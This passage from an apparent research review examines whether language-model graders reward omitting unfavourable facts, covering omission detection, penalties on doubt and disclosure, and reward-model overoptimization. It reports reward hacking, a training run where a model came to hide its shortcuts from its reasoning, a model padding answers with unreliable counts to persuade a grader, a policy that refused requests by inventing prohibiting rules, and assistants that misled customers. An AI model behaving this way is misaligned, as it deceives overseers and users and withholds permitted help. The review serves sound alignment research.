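The pipeline resembles the procedure that created the test, which could have given it an unfair advantage. The simple recipe used different prompts and did about as well on pairs, so an unfair advantage is less likely. In ten cases where the pipeline and the best single-prompt grader disagreed, a physician who did not know which was which agreed with the pipeline every time. However, the physician is one of the authors, who build evaluation tools commercially.

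Omissions were harder to detect in real notes than in the constructed set. On 261 notes from three commercial products, the pipeline flagged 52% of those with a verified omission and 22% of those in which an earlier review had found nothing wrong. The optimiser's prompt flagged 85% of the first group and 44% of the second. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions, because the pipeline reported about twice as many missing facts per note as it had on the constructed set. With a stricter threshold, the optimiser's prompt flagged 32% of the notes with a verified omission and 5% of the others.

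### Missing lines and missing answers

Clinical notes require judgement about what matters. Fu and colleagues removed that difficulty in AbsenceBench. They gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked them to list the missing lines, which a short program could do perfectly. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub.

They scored the answers by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the missing lines and lists few others. The best average was 71.2%, from Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, and no model scored above 40% on the code changes. They also inserted lines into poems and asked three of the models to find them. All three scored about 99%, compared with 74%, 33% and 30% for finding missing lines in poems. The inserted lines came from a Harry Potter dataset and would have looked out of place in a poem, so this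 comparison probably exaggerates the difference.

Fu and colleagues tested their explanation, that attention has nothing to attend to where a line used to be, by putting a marker at each gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5% to 52.1% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. This fits their explanation, but the markers also show where the missing lines were and how many there are, which would help any reader. A grader used in training could have such markers only if somebody already knew what the output lacked.

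The models in AbsenceBench date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better on such a mechanical task. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has some evidence from a later model. In the study, models had to correct answer keys, the lists of acceptable answers that graders use. Each key listed the words that fit a dictionary definition. Some keys had two wrong words added, some had two correct words removed, and some were intact. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model, caught 71% of the added words and restored 10% of the missing ones. The 14-billion version caught 86% and restored 15%. Both were about six to seven times as likely to catch an added word as to restore a missing one.

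That ratio does not hold for larger models, but the improvement is partly an illusion. The 72-billion version restored 38% of the missing words, and it also made about five unsupported additions to each intact key, compared with one for the smaller versions. Chen and colleagues then tested GPT-5.1 on keys with a mechanical rule, such as "contains a double letter", and showed it the full list of 15 candidate words. Here is how often it made each kind of correction:

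| Correction | When the key needed it | When the key was intact |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a wrong word | 94% | 64% |
| Adding a missing word | 64% | 54% |

GPT-5.1 was clearly more likely to remove words when the key contained wrong ones. It added words to intact keys so often that the nine-point difference in additions could be due to chance.

Reasoning may help with tasks like this, where the model can test every candidate. When GPT-5.1 had to write such keys itself, its F1 rose from 0.67 without reasoning to 0.98 with it. But Chen and colleagues point out that without a list of candidates, even a reviewer who can judge any word perfectly has to think of a missing word before judging it. If the reviewer can try only some of the possible words, it cannot establish that the key is complete.

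A gap in the answer key can also damage training directly, because correct answers missing from the key earn no reward. When Chen and colleagues trained policies on model-written keys instead of complete ones, final accuracy was 1.9 points lower on the mechanical task and 18.5 points lower on the dictionary task. However, the dictionary used as the standard for the second task itself lacks some valid synonyms.

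### Omissions that models make on their own

In all these tests, researchers chose what to remove. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) studied information that models themselves withheld from patients. In one scenario, a patient has ten days of alprazolam left, cannot get a new prescription, and asks how to taper off the drug safely. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give a schedule in all five of its graded answers, but gave one every time when the question came from a psychiatrist. The model therefore had the information and probably withheld it out of caution, which is different from hiding a failure.

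Gringras compared two ways of grading the answers. Gemini 3 Flash rated the harm from omissions on a scale of 0 to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 followed a more detailed procedure, which included checking each answer against a physician's list of six to eight critical actions. Of 551 answers that Claude judged to have harmful omissions, Gemini gave a harm score of zero to 477 (87%).

Gringras blames the rubric, which treats a refusal leniently if it refers the patient to help they can use. Two physicians applied the same rubric to 100 answers, and each agreed with Gemini at least about as well as with the other physician. But only seven of those answers also had scores from the detailed procedure, so the physicians saw few of the disputed cases. The choice of model also affects the scores. With identical rubrics, Opus rated omission harm 0.5 points higher than Gemini on average. The gap between the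 two procedures was 0.9 points, though the samples differ, so a better rubric would probably not remove the whole disagreement.

### How people compare

Human reviewers also miss omissions, though perhaps not more often than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing planted errors. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the factual errors. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians who had the source beside them found 50.4% of omissions. Neither study used the notes that Fox and colleagues gave to their graders, so these rates are not directly comparable with the graders' rates.

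The evidence on language models is also mixed. Fox and colleagues mention a study of mental-health chatbots by Hussain and colleagues (2026) in which models detected omissions better than invented content. The study measured detection with F1, which depends on how common each kind of error is, so the result may partly reflect the mix of errors in the data.

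## Do graders lower the score when an answer states unfavourable facts?

There is little direct evidence on premise 2, that graders lower the score when an answer states unfavourable facts. Most of the facts that Fox and colleagues deleted were neutral. The closest experiments took a text and added an expression of doubt, a low confidence score, or a statement about how the authors used AI, but not a report of a failure. In most of these experiments, graders scored the text lower after the addition, but the size of the penalty varied greatly between graders.

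### Doubt in a correct answer

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five language models as graders. Each grader received a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and judged whether the model's answer was correct. People had already judged the correctness of every answer. The researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "very confidently" to the answers without changing their content. The table shows how often each grader accepted 844 correct answers written by GPT-4.

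| Grader | No phrase | Confident phrase | Doubtful phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |

GPT-4-turbo was the exception and accepted slightly more answers when they expressed doubt. GPT-4o's drop was smaller, about seven points, on answers from another chatbot. Human judges' accuracy barely differed, at 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on ones that expressed doubt.

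With GPT-4o as the grader, expressing doubt turned an acceptance into a rejection for 19.4% of these answers and a rejection into an acceptance for 0.4%. In a GRPO group made up of the plain and doubtful versions of one answer, the plain version would therefore have an average advantage of 0.19. Under the best of the eight designs that Fox and colleagues tested, a complete note would have an average advantage of 0.27 over a note with an omission. The tasks differ too much to subtract one figure from the other, but a penalty on candour can evidently be similar in size to the weak deterrent against omissions.

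The penalty also depends on what other information the grader has. Llama-3-70B lost only three points in the table, where it could check each answer against a reference. In another test, it chose between answers from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo without a reference. It preferred GPT-4o's answers 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time when those answers expressed doubt.

### From the grader's preference to the policy's habits

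Those graders are now old, and the study did not train a policy on them. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found a similar preference in learned reward models and also trained policies. They appended a random confidence score to identical responses, from 0 to 3 in one version and from 7 to 10 in the other. The reward models consistently gave higher scores to the version with the higher number, whether the response was good or bad.

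Ordinary training with a reward model made the policies generally more accurate, but their stated confidence matched their accuracy less well than before. To test whether the reward model was responsible, Leng and colleagues compared two runs in which the policy had to state its confidence. One run used the original reward model, and the other used a corrected version trained to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. The run with the corrected version produced better calibrated policies.

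Another of their corrections leaves the reward model alone and changes the calculation:

reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, the average is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. In an invented example, the average is 1.0 and a weak answer scores 0.4. Stating a confidence of 0.9 lowers the reward to −0.08, while stating 0.1 raises it to 0.88. For a good answer that scores 1.6, the reward is 2.08 with a stated confidence of 0.9 and 1.12 with 0.1. Both corrections improved calibration over ordinary training without reducing accuracy, so a grader's preference for confidence is avoidable. But the formula can reward warranted doubt only if the grader gives the weak answer a low score.

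### Rules that make doubt expensive, and graders that reward it

A grader can penalise doubt without being biased. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that when a grader gives credit only for correct answers, declining to answer always has a lower expected score than the best guess. For example, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Of the popular leaderboard evaluations the paper reviews, only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit is minimal. However, the proof covers only declining to answer, and a correct answer with a caveat may still get full marks.

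Hedging can also raise the score. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, includes a safeguard against policies that hedge systematically to exploit the judge. Each caption may contain a number of uncertain phrases without penalty, and longer captions are allowed more. Every further phrase multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five of them multiply it by about 0.61. The safeguard is based on the assumption that vague claims could otherwise earn too much reward, which is the opposite of premise 2. But because it counts phrases, it can also penalise doubt that the image justifies.

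### What happens when authors disclose something

The most recent controlled test concerns a different kind of disclosure, authors' statements about how they used AI. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference, and changed only the section containing that statement. Six AI reviewers rated the versions from 0 to 10. Five were language models, and the sixth, Jev, was a model that returns a probability for each possible rating.

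Admitting that AI had helped with writing, code or research made no significant difference to any reviewer's rating. A statement that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, with the authors reviewing each step, significantly lowered three reviewers' ratings. The largest drop among the language models was 0.48 points, from Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 lowered its rating by 0.19. Every reviewer gave lower ratings to papers whose statement credited AI with all the work, by between 0.22 and 4.12 points. But that statement was also the only one admitting AI use in which the authors did not take responsibility for the content.

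The language models usually penalised disclosure less when they had to write a review before rating. Argon's deduction for the agent statement fell from 0.48 to 0.32 points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's deduction for the AI-author statement fell from 4.12 to 0.51. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro penalised an AI author slightly more after writing a review. Graders that write a critique first may therefore discourage disclosure less, though not in every case.

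How finely a grader scores matters at least as much as how much it deducts. When Argon gave only a rating, the agent statement lowered it for 44 of 147 papers and raised it for 8. In groups of two outputs that differed only in this statement, GRPO would give the version without it an average advantage of about 0.24. Jev's most likely rating fell by only 0.11 points on average, since most papers kept the same whole rating. But its expected rating, the average of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities, fell for 144 of the 150 papers, which would give the version without the statement an average advantage of at least 0.92. Many reward models produce similarly fine scores, so a small deduction for a disclosure could affect almost every comparison.

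A reviewer may have some reason to trust experiments less when an agent took part in the research, and an agent's role is not itself a failed result. Leysen and colleagues reply that the reviewers saw the same paper and lowered the rating without checking any code or data. Whether the lower rating is justified makes no difference to a policy in training, because the version that leaves out the agent's role scores higher either way.

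Evidence on the limitations that authors admit is less direct. Leysen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ye and colleagues in which AI reviews were far more likely than human reviews to raise limitations that the authors had stated. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) found that recent models draw most of their criticism from a paper's appendix, which human reviewers weigh differently from the main text. An author who admits limitations may therefore give an AI reviewer objections to raise, but that study did not examine scores.

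A grader can criticise an article and still give it a high score. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) compared AI and human assessments of academic articles. When an article had a low human score and a higher AI score, the AI review often named similar shortcomings to the human review, but in a more positive tone. Some AI reviews recommended more rigour while giving the top score. This is only weak evidence against premise 2, because the study did not compare versions of the same article with and without a given limitation.

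Instructions to the grader could also offset a penalty for stating unfavourable facts. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, instructs them that authors should generally be "rewarded rather than punished" for being open about limitations. How much this instruction changes the ratings is unknown.

### Google's accidental penalty

An accident at Google shows what can happen when training penalises disclosure. In a small training run, a penalty for reward hacking was also applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its final answer. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. The run was not part of any production model, and Google analysed it to estimate the effect of training on written reasoning.

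Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that the model discussed shortcuts less openly over the course of training, with hacking-related terms appearing 61% less often. But the model did not take fewer shortcuts. Features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

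These figures measure different things. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the associated features did, there would have been 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. On that rough assumption, the 61% drop in the vocabulary greatly overstates the drop in admissions, and most of the change is additional hacks that the model did not mention.

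The penalty was aimed at the shortcut, but a shortcut is easier to catch when the model describes it. A model can therefore avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by not mentioning it, and in this run the model came to mention it less. The agent with five tests could likewise learn to leave out failures if its grader saw them only in the report. However, this run concerned reasoning, and graders of final answers may also give credit for thoroughness. Models may differ in how easily they adapt. Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a discussion thread that quotes Google's figures, that Gemini models have more control over their written reasoning than OpenAI's models do.

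### Rewarding an honest account separately

If admitting a fault lowers an answer's score, one remedy is to ask for the admission in a separate text that cannot affect that score. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered the user and then, on request, wrote a second text called a confession. In the confession, the model listed the instructions that its answer should have followed, assessed whether the answer had followed each one, and noted any uncertainties.

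A separate reward model scores the confession on whether its list is complete, its assessment is accurate and it covers the uncertainties. That score is used only to train the confession, and the confession doesn't change the reward for the answer. Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can collect a reward for turning itself in and still keep what it gained by misbehaving.

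In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences, apparently to persuade the grader, although the counts were unreliable. In the confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This percentage includes cases in which the model obeyed, so if it had broken instructions half the time, it would have left 8.8% of its violations unconfessed. OpenAI attributes almost all the misses to genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had not noticed.

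OpenAI also used a weak grader that the model could fool to grade both its answers and its confessions during training. The weak grader's scores for the answers rose while a stronger evaluator's scores fell. Over the same period, the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all its violations. OpenAI attributes this to a truthful account being easier to produce than an invented one that would convince the grader.

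That explanation is more persuasive for false statements than for omissions. A model can leave one of the broken instructions out of its confession without making anything up, and the grader would have to notice the omission, which is premise 1 again. The experiment with the weak grader suggests that this need not be a serious problem, but OpenAI describes the work as a small proof of concept.

Rewarding the confession separately also leaves the original answer unchanged. An agent trained this way could still send its user a report on three successful tests and mention the two failures only in the confession. The user would learn about the failures only if someone requested the confession and passed it on.

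## What does research on overoptimization say about which grader flaws get exploited?

A grader that overlooks omissions and marks down bad news will have other flaws, and training does not exploit them all equally. Training can encourage omission only if the policy already leaves out unfavourable facts sometimes (premise 3). Much of the relevant research concerns overoptimization, the stage of training when the grader's score still rises while true quality falls. Early studies measured how far quality falls, and more recently researchers have run experiments to try to predict which flaw a policy will exploit first.

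### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to track true quality throughout optimization, but paying people to rate that many answers would have cost too much. In place of people, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on these labels to serve as graders, optimized policies against those graders, and scored the results with the gold model.

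They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the grader picks the one it scores highest, so the policy itself does not change. In reinforcement learning it does. For both methods, they measured how far the outputs had moved from those of the original policy, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new is the probability of an output after optimization, p_old is its probability under the original policy, and the average is over outputs produced after optimization. Suppose an agent leaves failed tests out of 2% of its reports before training and out of every report afterwards, with no other change. Each report it now writes has become 50 times as likely, so the KL divergence is log 50, or about 3.9 (logarithms are natural). For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which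 is about 5.9 when n is 1,000.

The formulas that fitted the results use the square root of this quantity, d = √KL, which is about 2 for the agent. If R is the gain in the gold score, then:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β reflects the damage that builds up later. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gain from best-of-n would peak at 1 when d = 2 and fall back to zero at d = 4. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

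Making the grader larger or training it on more data raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the original policy. Penalizing the policy for moving away from the original had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

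### What the curves leave out

A decline in one overall score doesn't show which flaw caused it. Two policies' scores could follow the same curve even if one policy pads its answers and the other leaves out bad news. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to outputs that have drifted from those the grader was trained on, where a feature such as length no longer indicates quality. They also compare the decline to theoretical work in which optimizing against a grader that ignores relevant features leads to unlimited losses under certain conditions. A grader that overlooks missing facts fits that description, but the curves don't show whether missing facts contributed to the decline.

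The gold model also sets the standard of quality. If it fails to penalise the same omissions as the grader, a training run that steadily removes bad news will look like an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not capture differences between the gold model's labels and what people want.

A revision of these scaling laws adds the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model answers whose quality follows a normal distribution and prove an upper limit on the average gain:

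gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons used to train the grader, σ is the spread of quality among answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise the limit and risks overoptimization. More data raises the limit slowly. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises it by about 37%.

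Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and graders of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. A constant plus a multiple of √log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gain, though log M fit about as well for the smallest graders. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy rather than training one. Their law also treats quality as a single number, so it cannot predict which flaw a policy will exploit.

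### Predicting the first flaw

Lyu and colleagues used exposure to address that question, expressed here as the number of outputs with a given flaw that the grader is expected to reward in each training step. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A grader compared each answer with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward. The flaws were 14 kinds of worthless output that such graders sometimes accept, including a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" and a bare claim that the answer is correct.

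Only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 patterns, and three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 examples, with each pattern making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of them. They rotated these percentages across three versions of the policy so that a pattern's frequency did not depend on how readily graders accepted it. Before reinforcement learning began, they measured each pattern's exposure and recorded their predictions.

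The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven graders. A pattern counted as exploited if wrong but accepted outputs of that pattern were up by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs. It had the highest false-positive rate, meaning the grader accepted it most often, in only 6 of them, and it was the pattern the policy produced most often in only 2.

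Six further runs separated the two factors by planting only two patterns, in a smaller share of the examples (3% to 3.8% in total). In one run, the policy claimed authority for its answer in 2.1% of outputs, and the grader accepted 61% of those claims. The policy claimed to have a proof without giving one in 0.6% of outputs, and the grader accepted 90% of those. With 256 outputs per training step, the exposures were 3.3 and 1.35, and the policy exploited the claim of authority first. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in all six runs.

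A grader's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it. One grader was a version of another, fine-tuned to check answers. It was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (98% against 93%), but it accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, against 13% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned grader in all three runs and the original in one.

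Exposure predicts only which flaw is exploited first. In six runs, a second pattern took hold later, and each time the grader accepted it more often than the first. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, another can gain only if it does better. A pattern that is rare at the start can therefore still take over later, provided the policy keeps producing it.

### Why hard prompts mattered

All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the untouched policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None occurred on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. GRPO's scaling offers an explanation. In a group of eight where the grader accepts a share q of the outputs, each accepted output has an advantage of:

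√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

Early in training, the vulnerable graders accepted about a fifth of outputs on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones. An accepted "{" therefore earned about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem (1.7 to 2.0) as on an easy one (0.7 to 0.8). The graders were no more likely to accept the patterns on hard problems, so the advantage was larger there because fewer other outputs earned a reward. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, which could explain part of the result.

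### Applying exposure to omission

The table applies the formula to the agent that reports on tests, with invented rates and 256 reports per training step.

| Flaw | Policy produces it | Grader accepts it | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out failed tests | 10% | 80% | 20.5 |
| Claims that every test passed | 2% | 15% | 0.8 |
| Writes only a worthless string | 0.01% | 60% | 0.02 |

Omission could plausibly have high exposure in practice. A policy rarely writes a lone "{" unless somebody introduces it, but every summary leaves something out, and so does much of the human writing that models learn from. Acceptance is also likely to be high, since most of the graders that Fox and colleagues tested scored notes with and without an omission almost the same. A developer could measure exposure without training a policy, by sampling reports on tasks with known failures and counting how many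 leave those failures out. The relevant rate is how often the policy leaves out unfavourable facts in particular, which can't be inferred from a general tendency to be brief.

High exposure is not enough, however. The update favours a pattern only if the grader accepts it more often than the other outputs in its group. Lyu and colleagues express this as an expected advantage, where a is the acceptance rate of the pattern and q is the rate for all outputs:

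(a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

In mathematics this condition is easy to overlook, because most of the other outputs on a hard problem are wrong and the grader rejects them. With omission, the other outputs are full reports, so their treatment decides the outcome. Here are three possibilities, keeping the invented rates of 10% and 80% for selective reports:

| Grader accepts full reports | Grader accepts all reports | Expected advantage of a selective report |
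|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | +0.94 |
| 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 90% | 89% | −0.29 |

The exposure is 20.5 in every row, but training encourages omission only in the first row. So premise 3 cannot replace premise 2, no matter how often the policy leaves out unfavourable facts.

Prompts whose true answer is unfavourable may act like the hard problems. Suppose two tests will fail whatever the agent does, and the grader rejects any report that mentions a failure. If only one report in a group of eight left out the failures, it would have a large advantage. By comparison, on a task where the grader accepts six of the eight reports, each accepted report has an advantage of only 0.54. Such prompts could be more extreme than hard mathematics problems, because the policy can sometimes solve those. If better work could make the tests pass, each successful repair would also earn the reward, which would reduce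 the advantage of leaving failures out.

Applying these findings to selective reporting is an extrapolation. Lyu and colleagues studied worthless strings in mathematics, using a policy with 1.5 billion parameters and runs of 300 steps. A selective report consists of true and useful statements, and a larger policy may vary its omissions in ways that a list of 14 patterns could not cover.

Exposure also describes only errors in which the grader accepts a bad output. A grader that rejects an accurate report because it mentions failures makes the opposite error, a false negative. Yue and Vance found that consistent false negatives are the errors whose effects spread to new questions. When several graders shared a doubt, the trained policy learned to refuse, and combining the graders into a jury did not remove the effect. By analogy, a panel of graders would not protect candid reports if every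 member marked them down for stating failures.

### Biases that accompany good work

Lyu and colleagues planted flaws in the policy. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted them in the grader instead. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary rubric score whenever a second grader detects a chosen feature:

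reward = ordinary score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The bonuses rewarded particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a specific format. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each bonus on two sets of tasks, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. Because the bonus was separate from the ordinary score, they could see when the policy began to pursue the bonus at the expense of that score.

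The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were blessings on VerInstruct and the format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that this is because the policy produced these features too rarely on those tasks. If they are right, this would support premise 3.

In the other six settings, exploitation began between step 68 and step 478. To explain the range, Wang and colleagues calculated an odds ratio comparing how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful outputs during the first 60 steps. If a feature appeared in 20% of successful outputs (odds of 0.25) and 10% of unsuccessful ones (odds of 0.11), the ratio would be 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful outputs.

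| Tasks | Feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | Step 68 |

On both sets of tasks, the policy exploited features sooner when they were more closely associated with success. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on good outputs also makes their other features more common, so the policy produces the biased feature more often even before it starts exploiting the bonus.

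Omission could benefit from a similar association. An agent whose repair works has no failures to report, so reports that mention no failures will usually accompany good work. Reinforcing good repairs would also reinforce such reports, and the policy might then write them even when a repair failed. Omission requires a failure to leave out, so it would have a lower odds ratio than reports that mention no failures as a whole, which suggests that it would start later.

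Once exploitation began, the feature usually spread quickly, gaining at least 40 percentage points in the next 100 steps, but the format was an exception. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained policy to produce each feature, it managed the format in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%. Leaving out a sentence about a failed test is presumably easy, so this habit might spread quickly too. But the experiment did not test this, because all four bonuses rewarded something the output contained.

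General benchmarks did not always reveal the damage. A policy trained with the bonus for self-praise scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without any bonus. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark judged by a language model, with 10.5 compared with 8.5.

### Do stronger graders prevent exploitation?

A larger grader usually delays exploitation. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-model design with a newer gold model, gpt-oss-120b, and trained graders of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to match its scores. When the graders scored answers without reasoning first, the larger ones were exploited later and produced higher peak quality, but every policy had severely exploited its grader by the end. Rubrics written by the gold model made the 14-billion-parameter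 grader more accurate but did not prevent the exploitation.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found that a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class quickly exploited its grader, the weaker Flash Lite model, and exploited a still weaker grader even faster. Adding a critic that argued against the policy's answers kept the grader's performance from declining. Such a critic might point out a missing test result if it could see the record.

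It is less clear whether what matters is the grader's own ability or its advantage over the policy. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies on school mathematics problems, using graders that did not see the correct answers. Across 12 combinations of policy and grader, graders that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones tended to accept fewer wrong answers late in training. In two comparisons chosen in advance, the policy fooled its grader sooner where the grader had the greater advantage, which contradicts the idea that a larger advantage delays hacking. But Wang notes that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations. Graders of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three model families also differed widely in how far the policy could fool them, so size alone does not explain the results.

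Nobody planted these exploits, and they resemble selective reports more than a lone "{" does. Most were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one, every step was correct except the final sum, where the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. The weakest Qwen grader went from accepting 68% of the smaller policy's answers to accepting 100%, while their accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. A policy can therefore find some grader flaws through the errors it makes naturally, as premise 3 requires for omissions.

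When Liu and colleagues let the graders reason before scoring, the policies exploited them in a different way and earned high scores from the gold model too. The best-performing policy learned to refuse requests, invent a rule that prohibited them, and add a note praising its own refusal. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it refused and claimed that the platform did not allow essays. This policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where a different model was the judge, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. A rising gold score is therefore weak evidence of improvement when the gold model can share the grader's flaws.

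Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a less favourable result for reasoning. In creative writing, graders that reasoned first agreed with a gold model more often on a fixed set of stories than graders that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained against the graders that answered immediately reached a higher peak score from the gold model. The two kinds of grader had also been trained differently, so reasoning may not explain the gap.

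The two studies may be compatible. In Liu and colleagues' study, the successful reasoning graders had learned from the gold model's own written reasoning, while those trained by reinforcement learning alone led to the usual exploitation. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning graders by reinforcement learning alone. Their gold model also answered without reasoning and had learned from Reddit votes, so neither study establishes which policy people would have preferred.

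The format of the grader's verdict also affects what a policy learns. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared true-or-false verdicts on rubric items with ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings led to better policies in 10 of 16 comparisons, although they were not consistently more accurate. They produced fewer ties, so more groups of outputs had score differences the policy could learn from. Those differences could include a slightly lower rating for an output that states a failure.

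## What have training runs shown about selective truth-telling?

The experiments closest to the argument trained shopping assistants to satisfy customers who could not check the answers. After training, the assistants paltered (misled people with true statements) much more often. They also made far more false claims, so selective truth-telling was only part of what they learned.

### A shopping assistant trained to satisfy customers

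In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated shop. For each conversation they picked a type of product, such as televisions, and created three options, each with a price and eight features that could be present, absent or unspecified. The assistant saw the whole list, while the customer saw at most the prices and had to ask about the rest. Each customer had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution.

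The paper calls its standard method reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the feedback used in training came from a language model, so the experiment is direct evidence about language-model graders. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, reading a conversation with each of two stores' chatbots and choosing the store whose service was more satisfactory. In a check on ten scenarios, its choice matched the majority of 30 human participants every time. It was told to reserve the top score for accurate information when rating a conversation, but it could not tell which information was accurate because it never saw the facts behind the answers.

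Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on 10,000 comparisons from each shop setting, using two methods. With proximal policy optimization (PPO), they first trained a reward model on the comparisons, then used its scores for new answers to train the language model. With direct preference optimization (DPO), they trained the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

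To measure true quality, they looked at what the customer bought:

- A customer who buys nothing scores 0.
- A customer who buys a product without the required feature scores −1.
- A customer who buys a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable option, divided by the price paid.

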